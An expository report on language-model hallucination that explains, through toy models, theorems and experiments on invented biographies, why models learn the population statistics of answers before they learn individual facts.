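# Hallucination as learning population statistics before individual facts

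## Facts, population statistics and plausible errors

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible but false answer stated as fact. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and it answers questions by continuing them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models on biographies of invented people, one of whom, James Frida Zhu, is a native of Shanghai. If someone stops the training partway and has the model complete the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it will very probably produce a real city, such as Lima, but almost never Shanghai. By then the model has learned that a city belongs at the end of such a sentence, and roughly how common each city is, but not which city goes with which person.

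One explanation of such errors is that a model learns how often each answer occurs in the population before it learns which answer belongs to which individual, and until then it can only guess from the population. The other is that some facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must produce falsehoods at about the rate at which facts are missing.

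It can be hard to tell from a model's wrong answer whether the fact was absent from the training text or was there but not learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large and fully trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. All three replies are well-formed dates, and nothing in them shows which of the two explanations is correct.

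### The parts of a fact

In this report, a fact has a subject (whom or what it is about), a relation (the attribute being asked about) and an answer (the attribute's value). In the fact that the capital of France is Paris, the subject is France, the relation is "capital" and the answer is Paris. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, a 2019 paper, already writes facts as such triples. It tests a model on sentences with a blank, such as "Barack Obama was born in _", and counts the model as knowing the fact if the word it predicts as most likely is correct.

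Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, add two restrictions to make the mathematics manageable. The first is that each pair of subject and relation has exactly one answer, which excludes "a city in France" because Paris and Toulouse would both be correct. The second is that no two relations share an answer, so nothing can be both a president and a capital. Real text often breaks the second restriction, and even the invented biographies draw birthplaces and current homes from one list of 800 cities. But the restriction makes it possible to define "the right kind of answer" exactly, as any answer that belongs to the relation in question.

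The population statistics of a relation are the frequencies of its answers across all subjects, which statisticians call the marginal distribution. A population guess is an answer drawn from those frequencies without regard to the subject. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, where a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" so often follows "was born in". They also describe a model that predicts Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. That prediction uses the subject, but only how the name sounds. Names in the simplified settings below carry no such hints, so guessing is much easier to distinguish from knowing than it is in real text.

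### Loss, entropy and calibration

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens that might come next. Training compares this spread with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to make that token likelier. The penalty that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For N questions, where the i-th has subject sᵢ, relation rᵢ and true answer aᵢ, it is

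L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(aᵢ | sᵢ, rᵢ)

In words: take the probability the model gave to the true answer, take its natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average. A probability of 1 on the truth costs nothing. A half costs 0.69, one in fifty costs 3.91 and one in a thousand costs 6.91. Only the probability on the true answer enters the formula. (When an answer runs over several tokens, the losses of the tokens add up.)

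Entropy measures how spread out a set of frequencies is. If answer a occurs with frequency f(a), the entropy is

H = −Σ f(a) ln f(a)

This is also the average loss of a model that outputs exactly those frequencies for every subject. A model that instead assigns probabilities q(a) for every subject has an average loss of H plus Σ f(a) ln(f(a)/q(a)). The extra term is never negative, so no model that ignores the subject can have an average loss below H. Zucchet and colleagues therefore use the entropy as a no-knowledge baseline, since a model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals.

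Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Philip Dawid, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. This is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of all days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who announces 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and whose probabilities match how often it rains, is also calibrated and far more useful. The loss is 0.61 for the constant forecast and 0.51 for the better one.

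Cross-entropy also penalizes miscalibration. Someone who announces 60% every day in that town has an average loss of 0.79 and could reduce it just by announcing a lower number. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Consider all the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, training could still easily improve the model. No such improvement remains at a minimum of the loss, so the model's probabilities above the threshold should be about right in total.

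### A world of 1,000 people

A small invented world of 1,000 people illustrates these quantities. Each person has 4 attributes: birthplace, employer, university and field of study. Each attribute has 50 possible answers, all equally common, so 20 people share each birthplace. No answer belongs to two attributes. The world therefore has 4,000 facts and 200 different answers, each a single token. Three models of this world differ only in what they have learned. The values in the two right-hand columns of the table hold if each model draws its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

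| What the model has learned | Probability on the true answer | Loss | Right answer | Right kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list of answers (uniform over all 200) | 1/200 | ln 200 ≈ 5.30 | 0.5% | 25% |
| The population statistics of each attribute | 1/50 | ln 50 ≈ 3.91 | 2% | 100% |
| Every fact | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A model in the middle row always names a birthplace when the question asks for one, but it names the wrong one 98% of the time. It is a simple version of the half-trained model in the James Frida Zhu biography example. To get from the top row to the middle row, the model only has to sort 200 answers into four groups. This removes about a quarter of the loss (ln 4, or 1.39) before the model has learned anything about any person. To remove the remaining 3.91, it has to learn the 4,000 separate facts. Nichani and colleagues trained a toy attention model whose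 loss passes through the corresponding three levels in the same order.

All three models are calibrated. The uniform model gives every candidate a probability of 0.5%, and 0.5% of the candidates are true. The population model gives 2% to each answer of the right kind, and 2% of those are true. So a model can be perfectly calibrated whether it has learned the facts about every person or about none, and it can still be wrong 98% of the time.

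Large models trained on ordinary text have a fallback that resembles the table's top row. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's output layer encodes each token's overall frequency in the training text. In copies of the Pythia models saved during training, this direction formed within the first few thousand steps. It influences predictions more as the prompt gets vaguer, for instance when "In the Louvre, we can find the" becomes "In this world, we can find the". This fallback is cruder than a population guess because it reflects how common tokens are in general, not how common they are as answers to a particular question. It is still a statistic that the model learns early and uses when it has little other information.

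### Three things called confidence

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, and most definitions include a word like "confident". The word can mean at least three things, and a population guess is confident in only one of those senses.

Confidence often means assertive wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, a 2024 paper, calls this decisiveness and distinguishes it from the model's underlying certainty. A reply that flatly calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is decisive about his profession and much less so about his birth year. The invented biographies contain only flat statements, so a model trained on them will write flat statements whether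 the city it names has a probability of 2% or 99%, and its wording won't show how certain it is.

Expressed confidence also carries little information in chat models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the confidence several models stated was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the probabilities they had put on the same answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained to follow instructions, the confidence of the wording often rises and falls with the internal probabilities but is consistently too high. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats stated percentages and verbal hedges as separate signals.

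Confidence can also mean the probability a model assigns to its top answer. For the population model in the small world, this is 2%, no matter how firmly it words the answer.

A model makes an overconfident error when it gives a wrong answer more probability than the population statistics justify. If it puts 90% on the wrong birthplace and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining 49, the true birthplace gets about 0.2%, and the loss on that question is 6.19. That is higher than the loss of both the population guess (3.91) and the uniform model (5.30).

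A model that has stored 37% of the facts perfectly and makes an overconfident error of this size on all the others would have an average loss of about 3.91, the same as a model that has stored none of them. A loss below the baseline proves that a model has learned something about individuals, but a loss at the baseline does not rule that out.

The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict between two of the papers. Nichani and colleagues use "hallucination" for the stage in which the model reproduces the population statistics. Zucchet and colleagues use it for overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data, and they report that these appear only once the model starts learning about individuals, as the earlier stage is ending. Both can be right, because the first paper describes answers stated without hedging despite their low probability, while the second describes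 wrong answers that the model gives a high probability. The broad sense of hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated as fact, covers both.

### When one answer is common

Some cities are more common birthplaces than others. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people come from one large city and the other 700 are spread evenly over the remaining 49 cities. The entropy of the birthplaces drops from 3.91 to 3.34. A model that has learned only the population statistics gives the large city a probability of 30% and every other city about 1.4%, whoever the question is about.

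The program's answers depend on how it chooses from these probabilities. If it draws at random, it names the large city for about 300 people and is correct for about 90 of them. It is also correct for about 10 of the others. The remaining answers, roughly 900, are wrong and spread over all 50 cities. If the program always chooses the most likely city instead, it names the large city for everyone. This is correct for 300 people, three times as many as with random draws, and gives the same wrong city for the other 700.

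The model still assigns the large city a probability of 30%, and that city is correct for 30% of the people, so the 700 identical errors don't show overconfidence, even though they look like a firm belief. Asking again doesn't reveal the model's uncertainty under the likeliest-answer rule, because the reply is always the same, whereas two random draws would agree only one time in ten. Researchers often treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign of certainty. Kalai and colleagues, for example, tested a safeguard in which a model answers only if two independent attempts are consistent. Such a check can catch a population guess when the attempts are random draws, but not when the model always gives its likeliest answer.

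A skewed population also inflates a model's accuracy. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2023 paper whose invented biographies Zucchet's group later adapted, sets each person's work city to the location of their employer's headquarters, and 13.7% of the companies are based in New York. A model that always answers "New York" when asked for a work city is therefore right 13.7% of the time without knowing anything about anyone, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that it has learned where individuals work.

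Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found something similar in an older model, BERT. They built a test set covering 41 relations in which all the answers to a relation were equally common. On average, the most frequent true answer to a relation accounted for 1.7% of the cases, but the model's most frequent prediction accounted for 27%, and only about 16% of its predictions were correct. When they hid the subject, the probabilities BERT gave for the blank still correlated above 0.6 with its ordinary predictions in more than half of the relations. Some of the concentration on one answer probably comes from taking the top answer each time, which can turn even a mild preference for London into "London" for nearly everybody. But the hidden-subject test suggests that for many relations the name in the question had rather little effect on BERT's predictions.

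## Why a toy attention model learns the kind of answer before the individual answer

Even networks that process no language learn broad categories before individual items. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for how a deep linear network learns. Such a network only multiplies its input by two matrices of adjustable numbers (weights). It learns the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose from data that consist of patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. If the weights start near a tiny value ε, a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to (1/s) ln(s/ε) to learn. The contrast between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the contrast between birds and fish, so the network learns it sooner. In the meantime it makes errors that nothing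 in the data supports. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises while it has learned only that a salmon is an animal, then falls once it separates fish from birds. A network with a single matrix learns all the patterns at about the same time and never makes such errors.

The earliest stage can be even cruder. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants that do not depend on the input) start by learning the average output and ignoring the input when the data has a certain symmetry. They saw the same early stage in image-recognition networks and in people who practiced a category-learning task over three days. A population guess is one step more specific, because it depends on the relation.

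### Facts hidden among noise tokens

Nichani and colleagues studied a task in which the model also has to find the relevant tokens. Each example is a sequence of T tokens. One token names a subject and another names a relation, both at random positions. The last token marks the end of the sequence, and the other T − 3 are noise tokens, which have no bearing on the answer. Given the whole sequence, the model has to predict the answer that belongs to this subject and relation.

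The model is a single attention head, the part of a transformer that lets a prediction draw on earlier tokens. A standard head uses a softmax function to turn its attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Nichani and colleagues leave that step out, which makes the attention linear. They also give every token an embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) at right angles to all the others, so what the model learns about one token does not interfere with what it learns about another.

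Two matrices remain to be trained. The key-query matrix sets how much attention the head pays to each token z, a number written here as k(z). The output-value matrix sets how strongly token z supports each answer a, written v(a, z). The score of an answer is then

score(a) = Σ k(z) · v(a, z)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the sequence. A softmax over the answers turns these scores into probabilities.

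After successful training, the token "capital" raises the score of every capital, and the token "France" raises the score of every answer about France, including its capital and its president. Paris gets the highest score because it is the only answer that both tokens raise. If the model has learned the weights for "capital" but not for "France", it raises the scores of all capitals and nothing singles out Paris. The model therefore makes a population guess when the relation weights in the two matrices are large and the subject weights are still close to zero.

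The model is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and all its weights start small and positive. The difference between k(z)² and the sum of the squares of v(a, z) stays constant during training, so each k(z) and its v(a, z) grow together. This keeps the attention on any token from shrinking to zero, which Nichani and colleagues use to prove that the loss eventually falls to zero. The model can therefore learn every fact, and the remaining question is the order in which it learns them.

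### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem on the order of learning concerns S subjects and R relations, with every pair equally likely to come up. D is the largest number of different answers that any relation has. The theorem makes two assumptions about size:

- There are many more subjects than relations: S ≥ 8R√(2D).
- There are at least 4R√(2D)·T different noise tokens, so that each one is rare.

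Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε, there is a starting size α for the weights and a time T* with two properties. Up to T*, every weight that belongs to a subject token or a noise token stays below √α, which is tiny. And at some moment before T*, every sequence that contains relation r satisfies

Σ (p*(a | r) − p(a))² ≤ ε²

Here p(a) is the probability the model assigns to answer a, p*(a | r) is the frequency of that answer in the population statistics of the relation r, and the sum runs over all answers. At that moment, the model outputs the capital of a random country when asked for the capital of France.

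The small world of 1,000 people and 4 attributes from the previous section meets the first condition. Each attribute has 50 possible answers, so 8R√(2D) is 8 × 4 × 10 = 320, well below 1,000.

The theorem guarantees that the model reproduces the population statistics at some moment, but does not establish how long it continues to do so. The proof also requires initial weights so small that ordinary computer arithmetic would round them to zero. With 4 relations and 32 answers in total, its formula puts them at about e^(−10¹⁹). The theorem therefore shows that the stage exists in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether it appears under practical conditions.

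### Three levels of loss

Nichani and colleagues trained the linear model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation, or 32 answers in all. Every weight started at 10⁻⁵. The loss began at ln 32, or 3.47, the level of uniform guessing. It then dropped to the no-knowledge baseline of ln 8, or 2.08, and stayed on that plateau for a while before falling to zero.

A second measure, the relation-only loss, confirms what the model had learned on the plateau. It counts all the probability on answers of the right kind as correct, whether or not the answer belongs to the subject. This loss fell to almost zero while the ordinary loss was still at ln 8, so the model was putting nearly all its probability on answers of the right kind. The remaining loss came almost entirely from failing to match subjects to their answers.

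The experiment had 16 subjects, well below the minimum of 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 that the theorem requires for R = 4 and D = 8. The condition is sufficient for the intermediate stage but evidently not necessary. Nichani and colleagues warn that the stage may look different if subjects do not greatly outnumber relations, so it would be useful to know what controls it.

### Why the relation gets ahead

A later paper, *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026), solves a version of the task closely enough to explain this order of learning. It keeps the linear attention head and the orthogonal embeddings, but gives every pair of subject and relation its own answer. There are then S·R answers, all equally common. All subjects play the same role in this task, and so do all relations. If the weights also start out symmetric, they stay symmetric, and four numbers determine the predictions: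 the support v_S and attention k_S of the subject tokens, and the support v_R and attention k_R of the relation tokens.

The probability of the correct answer is then a product of two parts:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (S − 1)e^(−x_S)) × 1 / (1 + (R − 1)e^(−x_R))

with x_S = v_S·k_S/√R and x_R = v_R·k_R/√S. The left-hand part is the probability that the model's answer belongs to the right subject. The right-hand part is the probability that it belongs to the right relation, in other words that it is the right kind of answer. When all the weights are close to zero, the parts are 1/S and 1/R, which is blind guessing among all the answers.

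The loss is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, so it splits into a sum, which starts at ln S + ln R. If the model learns only the relation part, the loss falls to ln S, the no-knowledge baseline in this world.

The equations for the subject weights under gradient flow are

dv_S/dt = k_S / (√R · (S − 1 + e^(x_S)))

dk_S/dt = ((S − 1)/S) · v_S / (√R · (S − 1 + e^(x_S)))

At the start x_S is close to zero, so the bracket is close to S, and for large S the factor (S − 1)/S is close to 1. Then v_S grows at a rate of k_S/(S√R), and k_S grows at a rate of v_S/(S√R). Each grows in proportion to the other, so both increase exponentially, like e^(t/(S√R)). The relation weights follow the same equations with S and R swapped, so they increase like e^(t/(R√S)).

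Dividing one rate by the other shows that the subject part takes about (S√R)/(R√S) = √(S/R) times as long as the relation part. Li and colleagues prove this for the full equations, up to logarithmic factors. They also solved the equations numerically for S and R between 4 and 1,024, and the time ratio closely followed the square-root rule.

Two opposing effects produce the square root. A given subject appears in one example out of S and a given relation in one out of R, so training adjusts the relation's weights S/R times as often. But a relation spreads its support over S different answers and a subject over only R, so the relation's signal is weaker by a factor of √(S/R). This cancels part of the relation's advantage in frequency.

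The equations in the proof by Nichani and colleagues lead to a more general rule of the same kind. If a token appears in a fraction f of the examples and goes with n equally common answers out of A in total, its weights initially grow at the rate

f · √(1/n − 1/A)

In the experiment, a relation token has f = 1/4 and n = 8, which gives a growth rate of 0.077 if the 8 answers are equally common. A subject token has f = 1/16 and n = 4, which gives 0.029. The relation weights therefore grow 2.6 times as fast, even though the experiment has far too few subjects for the theorem to apply. The proof doesn't cover this case because it uses only an upper limit of 2/S on a subject's growth rate, which is about four times the actual rate here.

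The same rule gives the relation weights a much larger head start in the world of 1,000 people, where they grow about 62 times as fast as the subject weights. The rule also implies that a subject who appears a tenth as often as another takes roughly ten times as long to learn.

### A case with 64 subjects and 16 relations

Li and colleagues illustrate their result with S = 64 and R = 16. The subject weights grow at about 1/(64 × 4) = 1/256 and the relation weights at about 1/(16 × 8) = 1/128, so the predicted time ratio is 2. The table shows an approximate solution of their equations when all four numbers start at 0.01. Time is in the units of the equations.

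| Time | Right kind of answer | Right subject | Correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 840 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4.84 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.21 |
| 1,300 | 97% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 3.61 |
| 1,590 | 50% of subjects' answers resolved; kind 99% | 50% | 49% | 0.71 |
| 1,830 | 99% | 90% | 89% | 0.12 |

The relation part reaches its halfway mark at about time 840. At time 1,000, the model almost always gives the right kind of answer, but it is correct only 1.5% of the time, and its loss of 4.21 is just above the no-knowledge baseline of ln 64, or 4.16. The subject part reaches its halfway mark at time 1,590, when 99% of the answers are of the right kind and half of them belong to the right subject. This is 1.9 times as long as the relation part took, close to the predicted 2.

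Smaller initial weights make the stage more distinct. Starting from 10⁻⁵ moves the two halfway marks to about 1,750 and 3,370. The interval between them more than doubles, while each drop in the loss takes about as long as before, so the plateau becomes longer and flatter. Starting from 1 makes the two periods of learning overlap, and the subject part has already risen from 2% to about 6% by the time the relation part reaches 50%.

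Learning also slows once a part is mostly correct, because the errors that drive the gradient become small. Under gradient flow, the time needed to bring the error below δ grows roughly as 1/δ. This slows the subject and relation parts alike, so the ratio between their learning times remains about √(S/R) even when δ is very small.

### How the optimizer changes the order

The head start depends on the task and on the optimizer, the rule that converts a gradient into a change in the weights. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a strong signal produces fast learning. Li and colleagues compared gradient descent with idealized forms of two other optimizers, Muon and Adam, again with infinitely small steps.

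Muon treats the gradient of a whole matrix as a combination of independent directions with different strengths, and sets all the strengths to 1 before it changes the weights. In the output-value matrix, this removes the advantage that relations have under gradient descent, so the subject and relation parts take similar amounts of time to learn. For a fixed accuracy target, the ratio of subject time to relation time is about √(ln(S − 1)/ln(R − 1)), which is 1.2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations, and it approaches 1 as the target becomes stricter. Muon also largely avoids the slowdown near the end, because its training time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

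Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. In its idealized form, every weight moves at the same speed, and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. The result then depends on how the embeddings represent the tokens. Li and colleagues considered two representations, each with all its vectors at right angles to one another. A one-hot embedding has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A Hadamard embedding has entries of equal size that differ only in sign. Subjects, relations and answers can each use either, which makes eight combinations.

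The table gives the time for the subject part divided by the time for the relation part. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the numbers in the last column are only rough.

| Idealized optimizer and embeddings | Time ratio | For S = 64, R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, any orthogonal embeddings | √(S/R) | 2 |
| Muon, any orthogonal embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, one-hot answers | 1 | 1 |
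| Adam, Hadamard for all three | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, one-hot relations, Hadamard subjects and answers | √R | 4 |
| Adam, one-hot subjects and relations, Hadamard answers | √(R/S) | 1/2 |
| Adam, one-hot subjects, Hadamard relations and answers | 1/√S | 1/8 |

A ratio below 1 means that the model learns the subject part before the relation part. When asked for someone's birthplace, such a model would tend to name that person's employer or university. These errors would be implausible and would not look like population guesses.

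Switching between these embeddings does not change the facts, their frequencies or the functions the model can represent, so the order of learning does not depend on the task alone. This weakens any claim that a model must learn the population statistics first, although it leaves open how often the reverse order occurs in practice. Trained language models use learned embeddings, which are neither one-hot nor Hadamard.

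Li and colleagues also trained the single attention head with practical versions of the optimizers, using random batches of examples and momentum (a running average of past gradients). The weights no longer had to stay symmetric. Over 50,000 steps, the time ratios still varied with S and R much as the equations predict.

### A test on a small language model

A full transformer has many layers and trains its own embeddings, so the equations do not apply to it directly. Li and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a Pythia language model with 35 million parameters. They invented 8,192 people with six attributes each: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace. They wrote the resulting 49,152 facts as questions and answers, using four question templates per attribute for training and two others for evaluation, so the model had to recall the facts from new wordings.

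The model gave answers that belonged to the wrong attribute much less often than answers that belonged to the wrong person. This was true with all three optimizers: plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon. Almost all the mistakes were answers of the right kind that belonged to someone else.

The optimizers differed in how long this lasted. With stochastic gradient descent, the errors about the person did not fall much until about step 10,000. They fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy.

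These results agree with the theory in that the model learns the relation first and Muon shortens the delay. They are weaker evidence for the exact formulas. For 8,192 subjects and 6 relations, the square-root rule would give gradient descent a time ratio of 37, but the rule assumes that no two people share an answer, and the published comparison uses error curves instead of this ratio. Muon did not remove the gap between the two kinds of error, and AdamW did not produce the reverse order that the theory allows for some embeddings. It is hard to say how general these results are, since they come from one model and one set of facts.

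### Why missing data cannot explain the stage

In both mathematical analyses, the gradient is an average over all the facts, so every pair of subject and relation has equal weight at every moment of training, including throughout the plateau. No subject is held out, and no fact appears only once in the data. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact is absent from the training data, is exactly zero.

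Even so, for a period during training, the model answers a question about France with the capital of another country. The correct answer is in the data and already contributes to the gradient, but its effect on the weights is still too small to change the prediction. Training longer on the same facts would help, but adding more facts would not.

Limited capacity cannot be the cause either, since the same model later reaches zero loss. The training data also contain no false statements for the model to copy. The early errors differ from those in Kalai and Vempala's argument, which concerns facts missing from the training data. The Pythia test also suggests that missing facts are not the cause, because its training questions came from the full set of 49,152 facts, though the model saw them in random batches rather than all at once.

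### Attention, embeddings and initial weights

The proofs cover one attention head without the softmax, and each merges matrices that a real transformer keeps separate. Nichani and colleagues also trained a head with softmax attention and random embeddings, which overlap slightly instead of being exactly orthogonal. It went through a similar stage in which the relation-only loss fell to zero while the corresponding loss for subjects was still high. This suggests that the stage doesn't depend on linear attention or exactly orthogonal embeddings, but the experiment used a single small head and no theorem covers it.

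Li and colleagues start the subject and relation weights at the same size, so that any difference in learning time comes from the data and the optimizer. They can relax this assumption for gradient flow, where the initial size changes the learning times only by a logarithmic factor. Their analysis of Muon relies more directly on the symmetric start, and they leave the general case to future work.

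Orthogonal embeddings are also unrealistic because they require at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. They analyze a one-layer transformer with random embeddings, trained for three steps of gradient descent on a finite set of examples. In their task, a special vector marks the one informative token in each sequence, and the model has to find that token and map it to the correct label.

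They show that the model can learn this despite the overlap between embeddings. With more dimensions, tokens interfere less and the model needs fewer examples. Longer sequences make the task harder. Their result assumes enough examples for every token to appear at least once, so it too concerns facts that are present in the data. But their task has no separate subject and relation, so there is no "right kind of answer" that the model could learn before the individual one. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the order that the orthogonal model predicts.

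Another theory of a one-layer model also leaves the order of learning open. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) derive a conserved quantity that ties a token's attention to its support for answers, much like the one in the linear model above. From it they conclude that a trained model pays less attention to tokens that go with many different answers. They confirmed this in one-layer models with linear and with softmax attention, where the correlation between attention and the diversity of a token's answers was below −0.8. A relation token usually goes with many more answers than a person's name does, so a trained model should attend more to the name. This result describes attention at the end of training, so the model could still have learned the relation first.

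## The plateau in language models trained on invented biographies

The theorems about single attention heads leave out much of what a language model has to do, such as combining several tokens into a name and handling varied wording. Zucchet and colleagues looked for the same early stage in a small but complete transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. By default, they trained it for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 invented people. For a long stretch of training, its loss on the facts stayed at the no-knowledge baseline.

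### Biographies that test recall

Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current home. Every attribute has 25 sentence templates, such as "[name] is a native of [city]" for birthplace. Training uses 20 of them, and the other 5 are only for testing. A program writes a biography by choosing one template for each attribute, filling in the name and the attribute's value, and shuffling the sentences. It could write about 46 billion different biographies of the same person (20⁶ choices of wording times 720 possible orders), so a model gains little from memorizing whole texts.

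Zucchet and colleagues measure knowledge by the loss on the answer tokens alone. A model can predict most of the other tokens in a biography from the templates, so it could have a fairly low loss on the full text without knowing where anybody was born.

Several features of the data make the loss on the answers a good measure of recall. The name and the words that identify the attribute always come before the answer, so the model has everything it needs to look up the fact. The sentences are in random order, so the model can't infer an answer from its position in the biography. The test sentences use wordings that the model has never seen, so memorizing the string "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" would not help it complete a new sentence about his birthplace unless it had also linked him to Shanghai.

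### The no-knowledge baseline

The baseline for both birthplaces and current homes, which have 800 possible cities, is ln 800, or 6.68 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Birth dates have far more possible values than cities, and fields of study have fewer. The average baseline across all six attributes is about 6.8 nats, the same uncertainty as choosing among roughly 900 equally common answers.

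The baseline also gives a rough estimate of how much there is to learn. Six facts at 6.8 nats each come to about 41 nats, or 59 bits, per person. For 64,000 people this is 3.8 million bits, less than a tenth of a bit per model parameter, so a lack of storage space is unlikely to explain why the model takes so long to start learning individual facts.

### Three phases of learning

At the start of training, the loss on the answers drops quickly to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learns the population statistics. The loss then plateaus there for a long time. In the last phase, the loss falls below the baseline as the model learns which answers belong to which people.

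Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people in the training data from 4,000 to 256,000 and found that the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion. The plateau lasted roughly 64 times as many steps for the largest population as for the smallest. With a fixed batch size, each person therefore appears about the same number of times before the plateau ends, regardless of the population's size. Adding people to the data delays learning about everyone, including those who were already in it.

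The same phases appeared in models of different sizes, at different learning rates and in a recurrent architecture, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. The plateau is therefore not specific to one learning rate, and it probably does not depend on attention. Any network that answers these questions has to bring information about the name to the position where it predicts the answer.

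The model retains little about the people whose biographies it is trained on during the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues conclude in a conference poster that it forgets data from this period. It may still be learning something general, such as how to look up a person by name. The loss could stay constant whether or not this is happening, so they examined the model's attention.

### What attention patching does

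Recalling a fact about James Frida Zhu takes at least two steps. The model has to combine the parts of the name, because other people are also called James or Zhu, and then bring information about this person to the position just before the answer. In a transformer, both steps rely on attention. The attention pattern sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, and other weights determine what information it takes.

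Attention patching tests whether learning these patterns is what holds the model back. It works as follows:

1. Train a reference model in the normal way and save copies of it along the way. Zucchet and colleagues used copies from steps 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.
2. Choose one of these copies and start training a new model from scratch.
3. For each training text, run the saved copy, record its attention patterns and use them in the new model in place of the new model's own patterns.
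4. Train all the other parts of the new model as usual and compare its loss curve with the original one.

The new model receives the reference model's attention patterns but none of its stored facts. It still has to learn how to use the names and which answers go with each name.

When the attention patterns came from late in the reference model's training, the plateau disappeared. The new model started learning about individuals almost immediately, even though it trained on the same kind of data and received no answers. In general, later patterns helped more than earlier ones. This suggests that the reference model learns where to attend during the plateau, although its loss barely changes.

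Attention patterns from very early in training were an exception, because they made learning slower than an untrained model's patterns did. An untrained model spreads its attention fairly evenly. If the text so far is "James Frida Zhu is a native of", each of the seven words gets about a seventh of the attention, so the name gets about 43% in total. This passes on some of the information in the name, though crudely.

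During the first phase of training, attention shifts to the words that identify the attribute, such as "native of". This reduces the loss because the model needs only these words to guess from population statistics, but it also takes attention away from the name. A new model that has to use these attention patterns throughout its training gets little information about whom the sentence describes. In normal training the patterns can still change, and attention moves to the name during the plateau.

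This matches the order in the toy attention model, where the relation weights grow before the subject weights. It also shows that the early solution can interfere with the later one. The model first learns to attend to the part of the sentence that is immediately useful, then has to partly undo this to learn anything about individuals.

### The same bottleneck in arithmetic tasks

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found a similar bottleneck in tasks that involve no stored facts. In their main example, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers and has to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. The model quickly learns to copy the first number, then plateaus before suddenly learning the sums. During the plateau, it tends to repeat the same token.

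The share of attention on the numbers that each output depends on rose gradually and was already growing while the loss hardly moved. Multiplying the attention on these numbers by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and reducing that attention lengthened it.

The researchers also copied parts of a fully trained model into a new one and trained the rest. When they copied the attention and embeddings, the new model showed no significant plateau. As a control, they copied the feedforward layer, or just the embeddings and output layer, and the plateau was nearly unchanged.

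### Why does the loss stay at the baseline?

Attention patching shows what the model is learning during the plateau, but it does not fully explain why the plateau lasts so long. One explanation is that training starts near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but slopes downward in some directions. Gradient descent is slow there because its steps shrink with the slope. This is why the subject weights in the toy attention model grow slowly at first.

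The model may also have seen each person too rarely. A single biography isn't enough to establish whether Shanghai is a lasting fact about James Frida Zhu or just a city that happened to appear after his name. Only more biographies of him can show whether the city stays the same.

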